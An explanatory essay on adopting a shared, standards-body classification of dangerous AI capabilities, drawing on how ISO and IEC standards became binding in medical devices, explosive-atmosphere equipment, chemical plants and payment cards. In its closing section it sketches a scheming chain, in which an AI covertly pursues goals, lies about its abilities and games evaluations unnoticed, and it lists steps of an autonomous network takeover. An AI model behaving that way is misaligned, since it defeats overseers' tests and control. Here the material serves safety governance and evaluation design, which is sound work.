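# Adopting a shared classification of AI capabilities by reference: what ISO and IEC standards in hazardous industries show

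## What a capability threshold is and what it means to adopt a standard by reference

A frontier safety policy sets out which abilities of an AI company's models would call for which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These policies go by different names. California law uses the term "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as that company's framework under the law.

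Each AI company writes its safety policy alone, so each sets its own capability thresholds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies instead cite a common list of capabilities written by a standards body. Electricians and builders already use shared wiring rules in this way.

### A threshold as an if-then rule

The core of a frontier safety policy is a rule that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place. X is the capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the policy requires further assessment or stronger safeguards. Y might be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) or limits on who may use the model. The company commits to hold back release or stop development if it has no adequate Y.

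OpenAI's policy sets two capability thresholds in each risk area it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In 2026, having rated earlier models "High", OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in cyber-attacks. That conclusion requires less evidence than showing that a model has the ability.

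The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the industry's own body, describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. People ultimately care about harm, but a company can test a model's abilities before release, while it can only learn afterwards how many people misuse the model and how well they succeed.

Companies do not all use the same proxy, however. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on consequences, and a model reaches it if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative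 AI. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. Anterola and colleagues compute the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage from each success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it:

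N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀

In an invented example, criminals without AI attempt 1,000 attacks a year, succeed in 10% of them and do $1 million of damage each time, or $100 million in total. A new model can run the whole attack unaided, but the criminals were already good at it, so their success rate rises only to 11% and the added harm is $10 million. If the model also draws in newcomers and attempts triple, the added harm is $230 million. A tester in a laboratory would see the same ability in both cases. The model would also be classified the same way in both cases under OpenAI's threshold, but might not be under Google DeepMind's.

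Anterola and colleagues judge that the two companies describe roughly the same harm. They think a common unit is feasible at this level, though the values in their translation are illustrative guesses. For now, someone who reads that one company's model is "High" and another's is below its threshold cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

Even a single threshold can be ambiguous. OpenAI's "High" level for biology applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, points out that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that thresholds across the industry often don't specify whether the attacker using the model is a beginner or an expert. A company that tests only with beginners may then underestimate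 the risk.

### ISO, IEC and the meaning of consensus

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, consists of national standards bodies, one from each member country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology, and the two organisations run a joint committee for information technology. A small working group of experts drafts a standard, a larger committee works towards agreement on it, and national members vote on it. ISO committees can choose a timescale of 18, 24 or 36 months for this process.

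The result is a consensus standard. ISO/IEC Guide 2, the field's basic vocabulary, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, in the text reproduced by the Croatian standards body HZN. A frontier safety policy involves neither consensus nor a recognized body, because one company writes and approves it and can rewrite it the following month.

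Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online dictionary, repeats the Guide 2 definition of *consensus* as general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to consider every party's view and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not mean unanimity. A lone objector with a minor complaint therefore cannot hold up a standard. A leading AI developer that kept objecting to where a biological-weapons level begins probably could, because it would be difficult to call the company unimportant or its objection insubstantial. The definition contains no test for "important" or "substantial", so committees have to use their judgement.

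*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared AI companies' policies with international standards for risk management. The policies appeared quickly and were specific to frontier AI, but they often left basic matters implicit, including why a company had chosen a given threshold. The standards had a mature vocabulary and decades of use in high-stakes industries, but they were often abstract, and their committees updated them much more slowly than AI developed.

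### Four kinds of standard

Four kinds of ISO standard matter here, and they would serve quite different purposes for AI.

| Kind of standard | What it contains | What an AI version might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and classifications | Names, definitions, categories or levels | A definition of "can attack a defended network unaided", with the levels above and below it |
| Test methods | Procedures, sampling, statistics, the order of tests | The tasks to set a model, the tools to give it and the number of attempts to allow |
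| Product requirements | Conditions a product must meet to be fit for its purpose | The safeguards a model at a given level must have before release |
| Management systems | A model for how an organisation runs its affairs | Who in the company sets thresholds, and how often they review them |

The first row is slightly broader than the official category. Electropedia (2013) defines a *terminology standard* as one that covers terms, usually with definitions and sometimes with explanatory notes or examples. A classification also orders or groups those terms. ISO 4217, the list of currency codes, is a familiar example. It specifies which currency "EUR" stands for but imposes no duty on any bank.

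Only the first two kinds are suited to carrying a shared threshold, which needs a definition of the line and a procedure for finding out which side of it a model falls on. The procedure comes from a *testing standard*, which Electropedia (2013) describes as a standard concerned with test methods, sometimes with rules on sampling or statistics as well. The definition is much less useful without the procedure, because two companies could share a definition word for word and still disagree about a model if one allowed the model a single attempt at each task and the other allowed ten.

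A product standard could also contain a threshold, though mostly by borrowing it from other standards. HZN's *Types of standards* notes that such a standard may include terminology and testing "directly or by reference". It would then set the safeguards, the "then" half of the rule, which Pistillo's proposal leaves to the companies.

AI companies already use management-system standards. Anthropic described a security programme aligned with ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security, in plans published in October 2024. This is useful for security, but management-system standards cover how an organisation makes and reviews its decisions, so two companies could fully comply with the same one and still set very different biological-weapons thresholds.

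### How a building contract adopts a wiring standard

Adoption by reference means making a separate document part of a law, contract or policy by citing it instead of copying it out. This is common in building work. *Electrical Installations*, a specification for building works on the British government's contracts website, makes the whole of BS 7671, the national wiring standard, part of the job by requiring all the electrical work to comply with its "current edition".

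The phrase also means that a specification's requirements can change while its wording stays the same. According to the *BS 7671* page of the IET, the engineering institution that co-publishes the standard, the 2022 amendment became obsolete after 15 October 2026, and the 2026 amendment is now the current edition. A client who uses the same specification for a new job today is therefore asking for different work. A specification that named the 2022 text would still require that text.

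Three separate questions arise about any arrangement of this sort, and discussions of AI standards tend to run them together.

For the wiring job, the document's technical content comes mostly from BS 7671, which neither the client nor the contractor wrote.

BS 7671 has no legal force of its own, as Gundry points out in *Statutory and non-statutory documents applicable to the electrical industry*, even though its cover carries the word "regulations". Standards New Zealand's *Regulations and standards* explains that no standard is mandatory in itself and lists several ways one can acquire force. A contract can require it, as here. A law can also require it. The American workplace safety agency OSHA, for example, wrote the National Electrical Code into its regulations by reference, according to the Standards Portal. Or a law can accept the standard as one way of complying while leaving others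 open. British practice comes close to this, since Gundry says work that follows BS 7671 is "likely" to satisfy the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989.

Conformity assessment means showing by test, inspection, audit or certification that someone or something meets stated requirements. ISO distinguishes assessment by the supplier (first party), by the customer (second party) and by someone independent of the supplier (third party). Certification is written assurance from an independent body, and ISO itself does not certify anyone. The wiring job combines these types of assessment. The contractor must arrange inspection and testing and hand over certificates, the client's contract administrator must be satisfied, and only firms enrolled with an outside body, the NICEIC, may do the work. If a defect is found within twelve months, the contractor fixes it at its own expense.

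The answers to the same questions are much less complete for frontier safety policies. Each company writes its own policy. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework, but the law has begun to impose some obligations. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish a framework, describe in it how they define their thresholds, and comply with it. The statute does not set the thresholds itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capability, though each signatory still defines its own. Checking is the weakest part. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

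Citing a standard would change the first answer directly. It would change the second only as far as the policy binds the company, which depends on the sentence that cites the standard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, separates the measures Anthropic commits to whatever its competitors do from those it only recommends to the whole industry. A definition cited in a commitment would constrain Anthropic to some extent, but one cited in a recommendation would have almost no effect. The third answer would not change unless people also agreed on the tests and on who runs them.

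### The proposal of January 2025

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants companies to replace their separate thresholds with a shared taxonomy, meaning a classification with defined categories and rules for placing things in them. Its entries would be "precursory capabilities", simpler abilities that a model must have before it can have a more dangerous one. A body such as ISO or IEC would write the taxonomy by consensus, perhaps building on an earlier agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, and companies would adopt it by reference. Each company would then decide which of the listed abilities pose unacceptable risk without protective measures, and commit to those measures in advance. Pistillo expects clearer triggers for these measures to make the policies easier for outsiders to verify. That seems right, but adopting a taxonomy would not by itself give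 anyone the job of verifying them.

It is unclear whether a shared classification can do for AI policies what standards have done in other industries, because AI capabilities change within months. The wiring standard's two amendments are dated four years apart. The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its policy lists four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. That period is a sixth of the time ISO's fastest track allows for developing a single standard.

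Two of those revisions suggest where a standard would help and where it would hinder. In April Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers could have taken a doubling of progress to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, so the company specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. A shared definition could resolve that kind of ambiguity once for everyone. In May the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it had in mind. A published standard would have kept every company that cited it on the old threshold until a committee agreed on a new one.

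Fast progress in the models is therefore only part of the difficulty. A scale can stay the same however quickly models move up it, but it needs redrawing when people learn that its levels are in the wrong places. In AI, they are still learning that from one month to the next.

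## How voluntary standards became binding in hazardous industries

Besides a contract like the one for the electrical work, three kinds of law can make a standard binding. A regulation can cite the standard directly, a law can accept compliance with it as evidence that a product meets a general requirement, or a regulator can order companies to follow good practice and treat the standard as an example of it. Depending on the route, an AI company that "adopts a standard" could be taking on a strict duty or almost none.

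### Incorporation into regulation: medical devices

Since 1978, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated how companies make medical devices. Its rules cover how companies manage the whole business, from design to servicing. In 1996 the FDA heavily revised these rules, and ISO published the first edition of ISO 13485, a quality-management standard for device makers. Later editions moved closer to the American rules. By 2016 the two were so similar that companies selling in the United States and abroad were doing some of their paperwork twice.

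FDA tried out ISO 13485 before making it law. In a 2012 pilot, it accepted ISO 13485 audit reports from manufacturers. It also joined an international programme whose auditors check ISO 13485 plus a few requirements specific to each country. In February 2022 it proposed replacing most of its own text with the standard. The final rule, FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), took effect on 2 February 2026, when the edition of the standard it cites was almost ten years old. FDA expects the rule to save about $532 million a year after costs.

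eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a medical device manufacturer to document a quality management system that complies with the applicable requirements of ISO 13485. eCFR's *Incorporation by reference* specifies the third edition of the standard, dated 1 March 2016. If a manufacturer fails any applicable requirement, including one on record-keeping, its device counts as "adulterated" even if it works perfectly, and FDA can act against the device and whoever was responsible.

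Commenters asked FDA what became binding when its regulation cited the whole of ISO 13485. The standard's introduction became part of the regulation, but its explanatory notes did not become legal requirements. ISO 13485 refers to other standards, but FDA incorporated only the definitions clause of ISO 9000, leaving out ISO 14971 on risk management. Where a definition in ISO 13485 conflicts with the American statute, the statute prevails. FDA also added its own requirements, so a company that meets only ISO 13485 has not fully complied. Citing an AI capability taxonomy would raise similar questions, because its definitions would probably depend on test methods in other documents.

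American agencies also need permission to incorporate a standard. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal regulations, has to approve each case under a procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference*:

1. When the agency proposes a rule, it summarises the standard and explains how the people affected can get hold of it. Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) introduced this duty to explain.
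2. At least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication, the agency sends a written request for approval and makes sure that a copy of the standard is on file.
3. The final rule has to use the words "incorporated by reference", identify the exact edition and make clear that following it is a requirement.
4. The Director of the Federal Register approves or refuses within 20 working days of receiving everything.

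The Director considers whether the document is complete, easy to handle and reasonably available to the people who must follow it, but is not required to judge the quality of its technical content. The agency must judge that itself, and FDA did so by comparing the standard with its own rules and by working for years on the ISO committee that writes it. Approval covers only one edition, so ISO cannot change American law by publishing a new one.

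### Presumption of conformity: equipment for explosive atmospheres

European Union law often puts legal requirements and technical details in separate documents. Directive 2014/34/EU covers equipment for places where gas, vapour or dust could explode, such as refineries and grain stores. Its essential health and safety requirements are broad. For example, manufacturers must prevent their equipment from igniting an explosive atmosphere, whether the source of ignition is electrical or not, but the directive does not give the dimensions of a safe motor housing.

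The IEC 60079 series does give such details. One part covers flameproof enclosures, which are housings strong enough to contain an internal explosion. This part limits the gaps at the joints so that escaping flame cannot ignite the atmosphere outside. An IEC technical committee writes these documents, and CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology, adopts them as European standards. An annex to the European version shows which of the directive's requirements the standard covers.

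At this stage the European version is still voluntary and has no special legal effect. Regulation 1025/2012 sets out how it acquires one. The European Commission asks the standards body for a standard in support of the law, assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union. The text is then a "harmonised standard". Under Article 12 of the directive, the authorities must presume that a product conforming to the standard also meets the essential requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" does not apply to an identical text whose reference has not been published in the Official Journal.

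A manufacturer can design its equipment without following the standard, but it then has to explain in its technical file how the design meets the essential requirements. This is harder than citing a published standard, and manufacturers have little reason to do it for an ordinary product. They may have no choice if the product is unusual, because the committee that wrote the standard may not have considered anything like it.

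For equipment intended for the most dangerous locations, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national government) must examine the design whether or not the manufacturer follows the standard. National market surveillance authorities can later order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a product, and member states set the penalties for breaching the directive. Departing from IEC 60079 is not an offence in itself.

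The Commission can also take the presumption away. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a harmonised standard does not fully satisfy the requirements, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference to it. The standards body can keep selling the document, but companies that follow it lose some or all of the presumption. This power would be useful for AI, where a committee might need a year or more to correct a capability level that turned out to be too high. The EU's AI Act already uses harmonised standards in this way for high-risk systems.

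### A duty to follow good practice: chemical plants

OSHA took a looser approach to chemical plants. Its *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* applies to processes that involve listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases and liquids in one location. Employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", a phrase the regulation does not define.

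OSHA chose this vagueness deliberately. According to OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over OSHA's citations, the agency had considered referring to codes and standards directly, but commenters objected that some might be outdated and no longer represent a consensus on good practice. OSHA therefore used the general phrase in its final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992).

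In the same regulation, OSHA left the choice of engineering practice open but named a specific method for measurement. The regulation incorporates by reference the 1962 edition of a test method, ASTM D-86-62, which an employer may use to establish the boiling point of a mixture. A capability threshold is more like the boiling point than the engineering practice, because it describes what a system can do without prescribing a response.

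#### How ISA 84 became good practice

ISA 84 is a standard for safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, controllers and valves that bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. A committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA) published it in 1996. According to *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* (Summers, 2005), OSHA then reviewed the standard and asked for a "grandfather clause" covering existing equipment. After confirming that the clause was there, OSHA wrote a letter acknowledging the standard as good engineering practice.

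According to the letter (OSHA, 2000), an employer complies with the regulation as it applies to safety instrumented systems if it documents that it will follow ISA 84, then meets all of the standard and OSHA's other requirements for those systems. But OSHA refused to make ISA 84 the only acceptable practice. The standard also does not determine when a plant needs a safety instrumented system, and OSHA left that decision to the employer. Pistillo's proposal for AI likewise leaves the decision about protective measures to each company.

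The IEC published its own standard for the same systems, IEC 61511, in 2003. Gruhn recounts that ISA adopted that text in 2004 with one additional clause, and adopted the second edition without modification in 2018. OSHA also recognised the 2004 version, in a letter quoted in Control's *OSHA endorses ISA-84 standards*. An international standard had become part of American enforcement without amending the regulation. Recognition by letter is much quicker than FDA's procedure, but it gives companies less certainty, because OSHA states in its letters that they cannot create additional obligations for employers and that its guidance may change.

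#### What inspectors do with it

Galassi (2016), in *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, tells OSHA's inspectors how to apply the good-practice clause. Employers choose which practices to follow, and no type of document outranks another. For example, an American Petroleum Institute document and an ISO standard set similar but not identical requirements for installing relief valves, and OSHA accepts either.

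Once an employer has chosen a standard, OSHA presumes a violation if the employer departs from an applicable "shall", though the employer can explain why it did so. If the employer departs from a "should", there is no presumption, and the inspector has to assess whether the alternative is also good practice. Galassi also warns against picking individual provisions from several standards on the same hazard, because each standard's writers design its provisions as a package.

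Employers may write their own internal standards, which can be stricter than the published ones but must represent recognised good practice. An employer that meets the published standard but breaks its own stricter rules may still face a citation under other parts of the regulation, for example for not carrying out its written inspection procedures.

OSHA applied the good-practice clause after an explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, on 23 April 2004. Five workers died, according to *Formosa Plastics Vinyl Chloride Explosion* by the CSB, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. In a citation issued that October and quoted by Summers, OSHA found that the company had not documented that its control systems complied with good practices "such as ANSI/ISA 84.01". It also found that nobody had maintained, inspected or tested the systems, and that access to them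 was uncontrolled. OSHA also cited the company for not determining the safety integrity levels its systems needed, a classification that comes from the standard.

The words "such as" allowed OSHA to use ISA 84 as a benchmark without treating it as law. But the consequences were modest. EHS Today's *After Five Fatalities, OSHA Fines Formosa Plastics $300,000* (2005) reports that a settlement reduced the total penalty from $361,500 and removed the label "willful" from the three most serious citations. The total covered dozens of alleged violations, so the share due to ISA 84 cannot be determined.

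#### Where the duty gave way

OSHA lost a much larger case against BP over a refinery in Oregon, Ohio. The main dispute was about relief valves, which open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Material flowing to the valve loses pressure to friction in the pipe. If it loses too much, the valve may open and shut rapidly and fail. OSHA argued that good practice allowed a loss of no more than 3% of the pressure at which the valve opens, and that no other limit was acceptable.

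The American Petroleum Institute's standard recommended 3% but allowed more if "an engineering analysis" supported it, without specifying how to do one. BP had used this option to write a company policy allowing losses of up to 7% in existing equipment, with a lower limit for some valves. OSHRC concluded that 3% was good practice but that OSHA had failed to prove it was the only good practice. OSHA had proposed penalties of $2.87 million for 65 alleged violations across the refinery. Of the 56 items the commission reviewed, it upheld two, both about other equipment, with a penalty of $7,000.

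An AI standard could easily contain a similar opening. It might define a cyber capability by success on a set of tasks but let a company reach a different conclusion through "expert analysis". Two companies could then cite the same definition while using different thresholds, and the standard's own threshold would bind only companies that chose to follow it.

### Contract: suppliers and payment cards

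FDA does not apply its quality regulation to companies that make only components of medical devices, although it believes it has the power to. It notes that manufacturers can still require compliance in their contracts with each other. A sensor supplier may therefore have to follow ISO 13485 because its contract with a customer requires it. If the supplier failed to comply, FDA would not treat this as a breach of the regulation, but the customer could enforce the contract or buy its sensors elsewhere.

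Contracts can make a standard binding, as they did for payment cards, though the hazard there is theft rather than physical harm. In the early 2000s the card companies ran separate security programmes for shops. They issued a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, in 2004 and set up a council to maintain it in 2006. Visa's rules required its member banks to ensure that shops complied, and the banks passed this duty on in their own contracts.

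In 2010, hackers broke into the payment network of Genesco, an American shoe and clothing retailer. Visa decided that Genesco had not complied with the standard and collected about $13.3 million from the two banks that handled its card payments. The banks recovered the money from Genesco under their contracts. In 2013, Genesco sued Visa to get it back, denying that it had violated the standard.

The sum is more than forty times what Formosa Plastics paid OSHA after five deaths. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since Visa's charges included compensation for fraud. But it suggests that a private standard can have serious consequences without a regulator, provided someone in the chain can demand money or refuse business. Visa could do both, because few shops can afford to stop taking its cards.

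### Which route a frontier safety policy resembles

The four cases differ most in whether the company can choose another method.

| Route and case | What the company must do | Can it use another method? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation into regulation (ISO 13485) | Follow the cited edition and the regulator's additions | No, for any requirement that applies to it | FDA |
| Presumption of conformity (IEC 60079) | Meet the directive's essential requirements | Yes, if it can show that the method meets them | National authorities, with notified bodies checking some designs beforehand |
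| Duty to follow good practice (ISA 84) | Follow a recognised good practice and document it | Yes, if the method is also good practice | OSHA, subject to appeal |
| Contract (payment card standard) | Meet the standard named in the contract | Only if the other party agrees | The other party, and the courts if there is a dispute |

In each case, a regulation, directive or contract made the standard binding, and someone other than the body that wrote it had the power to enforce it. No standards body appears in the last column. ISO did not inspect device makers, nor did ISA fine Formosa Plastics.

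An AI company that cites a standard in its own policy most resembles an employer choosing a practice under OSHA's rule. It selects the document, decides how much of it to use and can write something stricter for itself. But unlike the employer, it has no underlying regulatory duty. An employer that chooses no practice is still subject to the regulation, and OSHA can hold it to a practice "such as" ISA 84. An employer that writes a weak internal standard also fails to meet the requirement.

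California's Senate Bill 53 fills part of the gap by requiring large AI developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework cited a capability standard, ignoring the standard could violate state law. OSHA similarly treats employers that break their own stricter rules. But the company could remove the citation in its next revision, and the statute would no longer hold it to the standard.

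Enforcing a company's own promises can also discourage it from making precise ones. A developer that defines a threshold exactly gives the state an exact test of compliance, and has less room to argue than one with a vague threshold. A common standard would help a little because the company would not choose the wording itself, but it would still choose whether to cite the standard.

The history of ISA 84 suggests how a voluntary AI standard might become binding. ISA published the standard in 1996, and OSHA recognised it in 2000 and cited it against a company in 2004. This required no new law because a duty to follow good practice already existed. An AI regulator with a similar general duty to enforce could recognise a capability standard by letter, but without such a duty the letter would have little force.

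Large customers could also write the standard into their contracts. A government department buying access to a model might require the developer to classify it under the common taxonomy and report the result. Whether developers would agree depends on how much they want the customer's business, and few buyers have as much leverage over AI companies as Visa has over shops.

### Who may read a standard that has become law

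Standards bodies pay for part of their work by selling documents. This causes little trouble while a standard is voluntary, but charging people for a text they have to obey is awkward. Commenters raised the problem with FDA, which replied that anyone can read ISO 13485 for free through a portal run by the American National Standards Institute. The portal's version is read-only, and people who want their own copy still have to buy one.

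European courts have gone further in treating standards as public texts. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), a builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that had swelled under the floors of a Dublin youth centre and damaged the building. Part of the dispute concerned a harmonised standard for such rock. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law and that the Court can therefore interpret it. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, and the Irish courts could still decide under their own sales law whether the supplier had delivered what the contract required.

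Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and Right to Know, an Irish organisation, built on that judgment by asking the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal in case C-588/21 P. It reasoned that people must be able to see a standard that has legal effects for them, and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court ruled on access to documents that the Commission held, and did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

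ISO and the IEC have resisted free access to European standards, many of which reproduce their texts, because it threatens their sales elsewhere. At the end of 2024 they sued the European Commission in the EU's General Court over its decision to release standards containing their material. A capability standard from either organisation would raise the same dispute if the EU harmonised it.

American courts have treated free access to standards incorporated into law as a copyright question. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting their standards online. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that noncommercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use. It found the evidence of harm to the publishers' market inconclusive. The standards remain under copyright, so the publishers can still sell them. ASTM also sued UpCodes, which runs a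 for-profit website of building codes. In 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order UpCodes to take down ASTM's standards while the case continued, and ASTM appealed.

Standards bodies have meanwhile asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would let them keep copyright in standards that become law if they provide a free online version for the public to read. This would make something like the FDA's current arrangement the general rule. The bill failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the House of Representatives in July 2024, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2025.

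For an AI taxonomy, publishing the test material would probably be a bigger problem than the price of the document. A fee or a read-only website would inconvenience outsiders trying to verify what companies do, but it would not seriously hinder them. Developers keep many test tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training, and detailed tasks on biological weapons could help an attacker. American law requires an incorporated text to be reasonably available to the people it affects. A regulator could easily make the definitions of capability levels available, but perhaps not the tasks used to determine which level a model has reached.

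## Drawing up the list of precursory capabilities

A standards body that wanted to classify dangerous AI capabilities would first need a list of them. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes how to build one, and Pistillo reused the method in the 2025 proposal. The drafters start with a high-impact capability, such as running a whole cyber-attack unaided, and work backwards to the simpler capabilities a model would need first. A company that finds one of these precursory capabilities in a model can then prepare for the high-impact one before a model gains it.

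### Event trees, "but for" skills and zones

Pistillo and Stix took inspiration from event trees, which engineers use in nuclear safety. An event tree begins with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. An engineer can follow a branch to see which failures together would damage the reactor, and multiply the probabilities along it to estimate how likely that is. Pistillo and Stix keep the idea of a sequence leading to disaster but drop the probabilities and most of the branching. An event tree can show several routes to the same accident, whereas listing capabilities as indispensable means assuming that every route requires them.

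Each precursor must pass a "but for" test, meaning that the action would be impossible without it. Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. More basically, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold a tool.

The skills form a causal chain from the most basic to the high-impact capability. Pistillo and Stix divide this chain into zones that run up to a "red line", their term for a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Hand-eye coordination would be in a zone far from the red line because people need it for many harmless tasks, while picking locks would be much closer.

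Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The chain begins with a model that can reason about itself and achieve goals. The model can next reason about people's power over it and about how its goals differ from theirs. It can then pursue its goals covertly and lie about its abilities or intentions, first under ordinary conditions and later under strong oversight. Finally, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing. Pistillo calls this an "initial, illustrative sketch", and a footnote in the earlier paper recommends replacing it with a network showing which skills depend on which others.

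### What the zones were for

Pistillo and Stix designed the zones to help companies share information with governments. They complained that in 2024 companies waited until release or later to disclose what their models could do. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May of that year and published its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, in August. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report high-impact capabilities, but gives them up to two weeks after they learn that a model has them.

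Under the zoning scheme, a company would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as its own tests revealed it, before releasing the model. The institute would guard the information more strictly the closer the precursor was to the red line, and might even classify it as secret. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that institutes in different countries should alert each other when a model reaches a listed precursor.

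Pistillo and Stix point out that regulated industries already share performance figures early. The operator of an American nuclear plant, for example, must propose a maximum power level when it applies for a licence. But the operator chooses that level, whereas an AI developer has to test its model to find out what the model can do, so the developer can disclose capabilities early only if it tests early.

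Governments now test some models before release, but the tests can come very late. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched it a few days later, so the government would have had less than a week to respond if the tests had revealed something unexpected.

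### Working through one chain

Pistillo divides the drafting into two tasks, agreeing on the high-impact capabilities and then on the precursors of each. (Companies would make a start in their industry forum before a standards body took over.) The second task breaks down further, so the whole procedure might look like this:

1. Choose a high-impact capability, and specify whether it belongs to a model working alone or to a person using one.
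2. List the abilities it seems to need.
3. Ask of each ability whether the high-impact capability would be impossible without it, and remove those that fail.
4. Put the rest in order, so that each ability comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Attach a test to each ability.

Suppose the drafters choose the takeover of a company's computer network by a model working alone. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides an attack into seven conventional stages: reconnaissance, preparing a weapon, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing software, controlling the compromised machine remotely, and acting on the objective. These stages give the drafters a first list.

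Several of the seven fail the necessity test. A model doesn't have to prepare its own weapon if published attack tools are enough. It doesn't have to deliver anything if it has a stolen password, or install lasting software if it can finish before anyone restarts the machine. The abilities that pass the test are more general. The model must learn enough about the network to choose a target, get past at least one security control, use access to one machine to reach others, and recover when an attempt fails.

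Getting past a security control on a single machine comes before moving between machines. Recovering from failure supports both, so even these few abilities don't form a simple sequence. The drafters could test the single-machine ability with "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. Testing the other abilities requires a cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to link many steps together.

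Experts have to judge how finely to divide the abilities, and different experts would probably produce different lists. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) notes that finding software vulnerabilities could count as one capability or as a separate capability for each type of vulnerability, and recommends whichever division makes testing efficient. Educational testing has the same difficulty. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) gives an example in which a panel divides a level of reading ability into three subskills, one of them a prerequisite for another. The panel records this as its own interpretation, and a second panel's version can exist alongside it. An AI standard needs a single list, but it could still include the reasons for each item, which would help the next committee correct the list.

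The "but for" test also excludes some important abilities. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends looking for abilities that let attackers operate on a much larger scale, as well as those that remove a bottleneck. In the earlier hypothetical cybercrime example, most of the added harm came from newcomers who tripled the number of attacks. The ability that drew them in was not necessary for any single attack, so a list of strictly necessary abilities would omit it.

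### How much a precursor reveals

Let H be the high-impact capability and P a precursor, and write Pr for probability. If P really is necessary, a model without P cannot have H. The presence of P is much weaker evidence. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that a model with P also has H is

Pr(H | P) = Pr(H and P) / Pr(P)

Every model that has H also has P, so Pr(H and P) is the same as Pr(H), and the formula becomes

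Pr(H | P) = Pr(H) / Pr(P)

Suppose that 2% of models have the dangerous capability H and 20% have its precursor P. Finding P in a model raises the probability of H from 2% to 0.02 / 0.2, or 10%. That justifies a closer look, but nine out of ten models with P still lack H. Once every leading model has P, the denominator is 1, so finding P leaves the probability of H at 2%.

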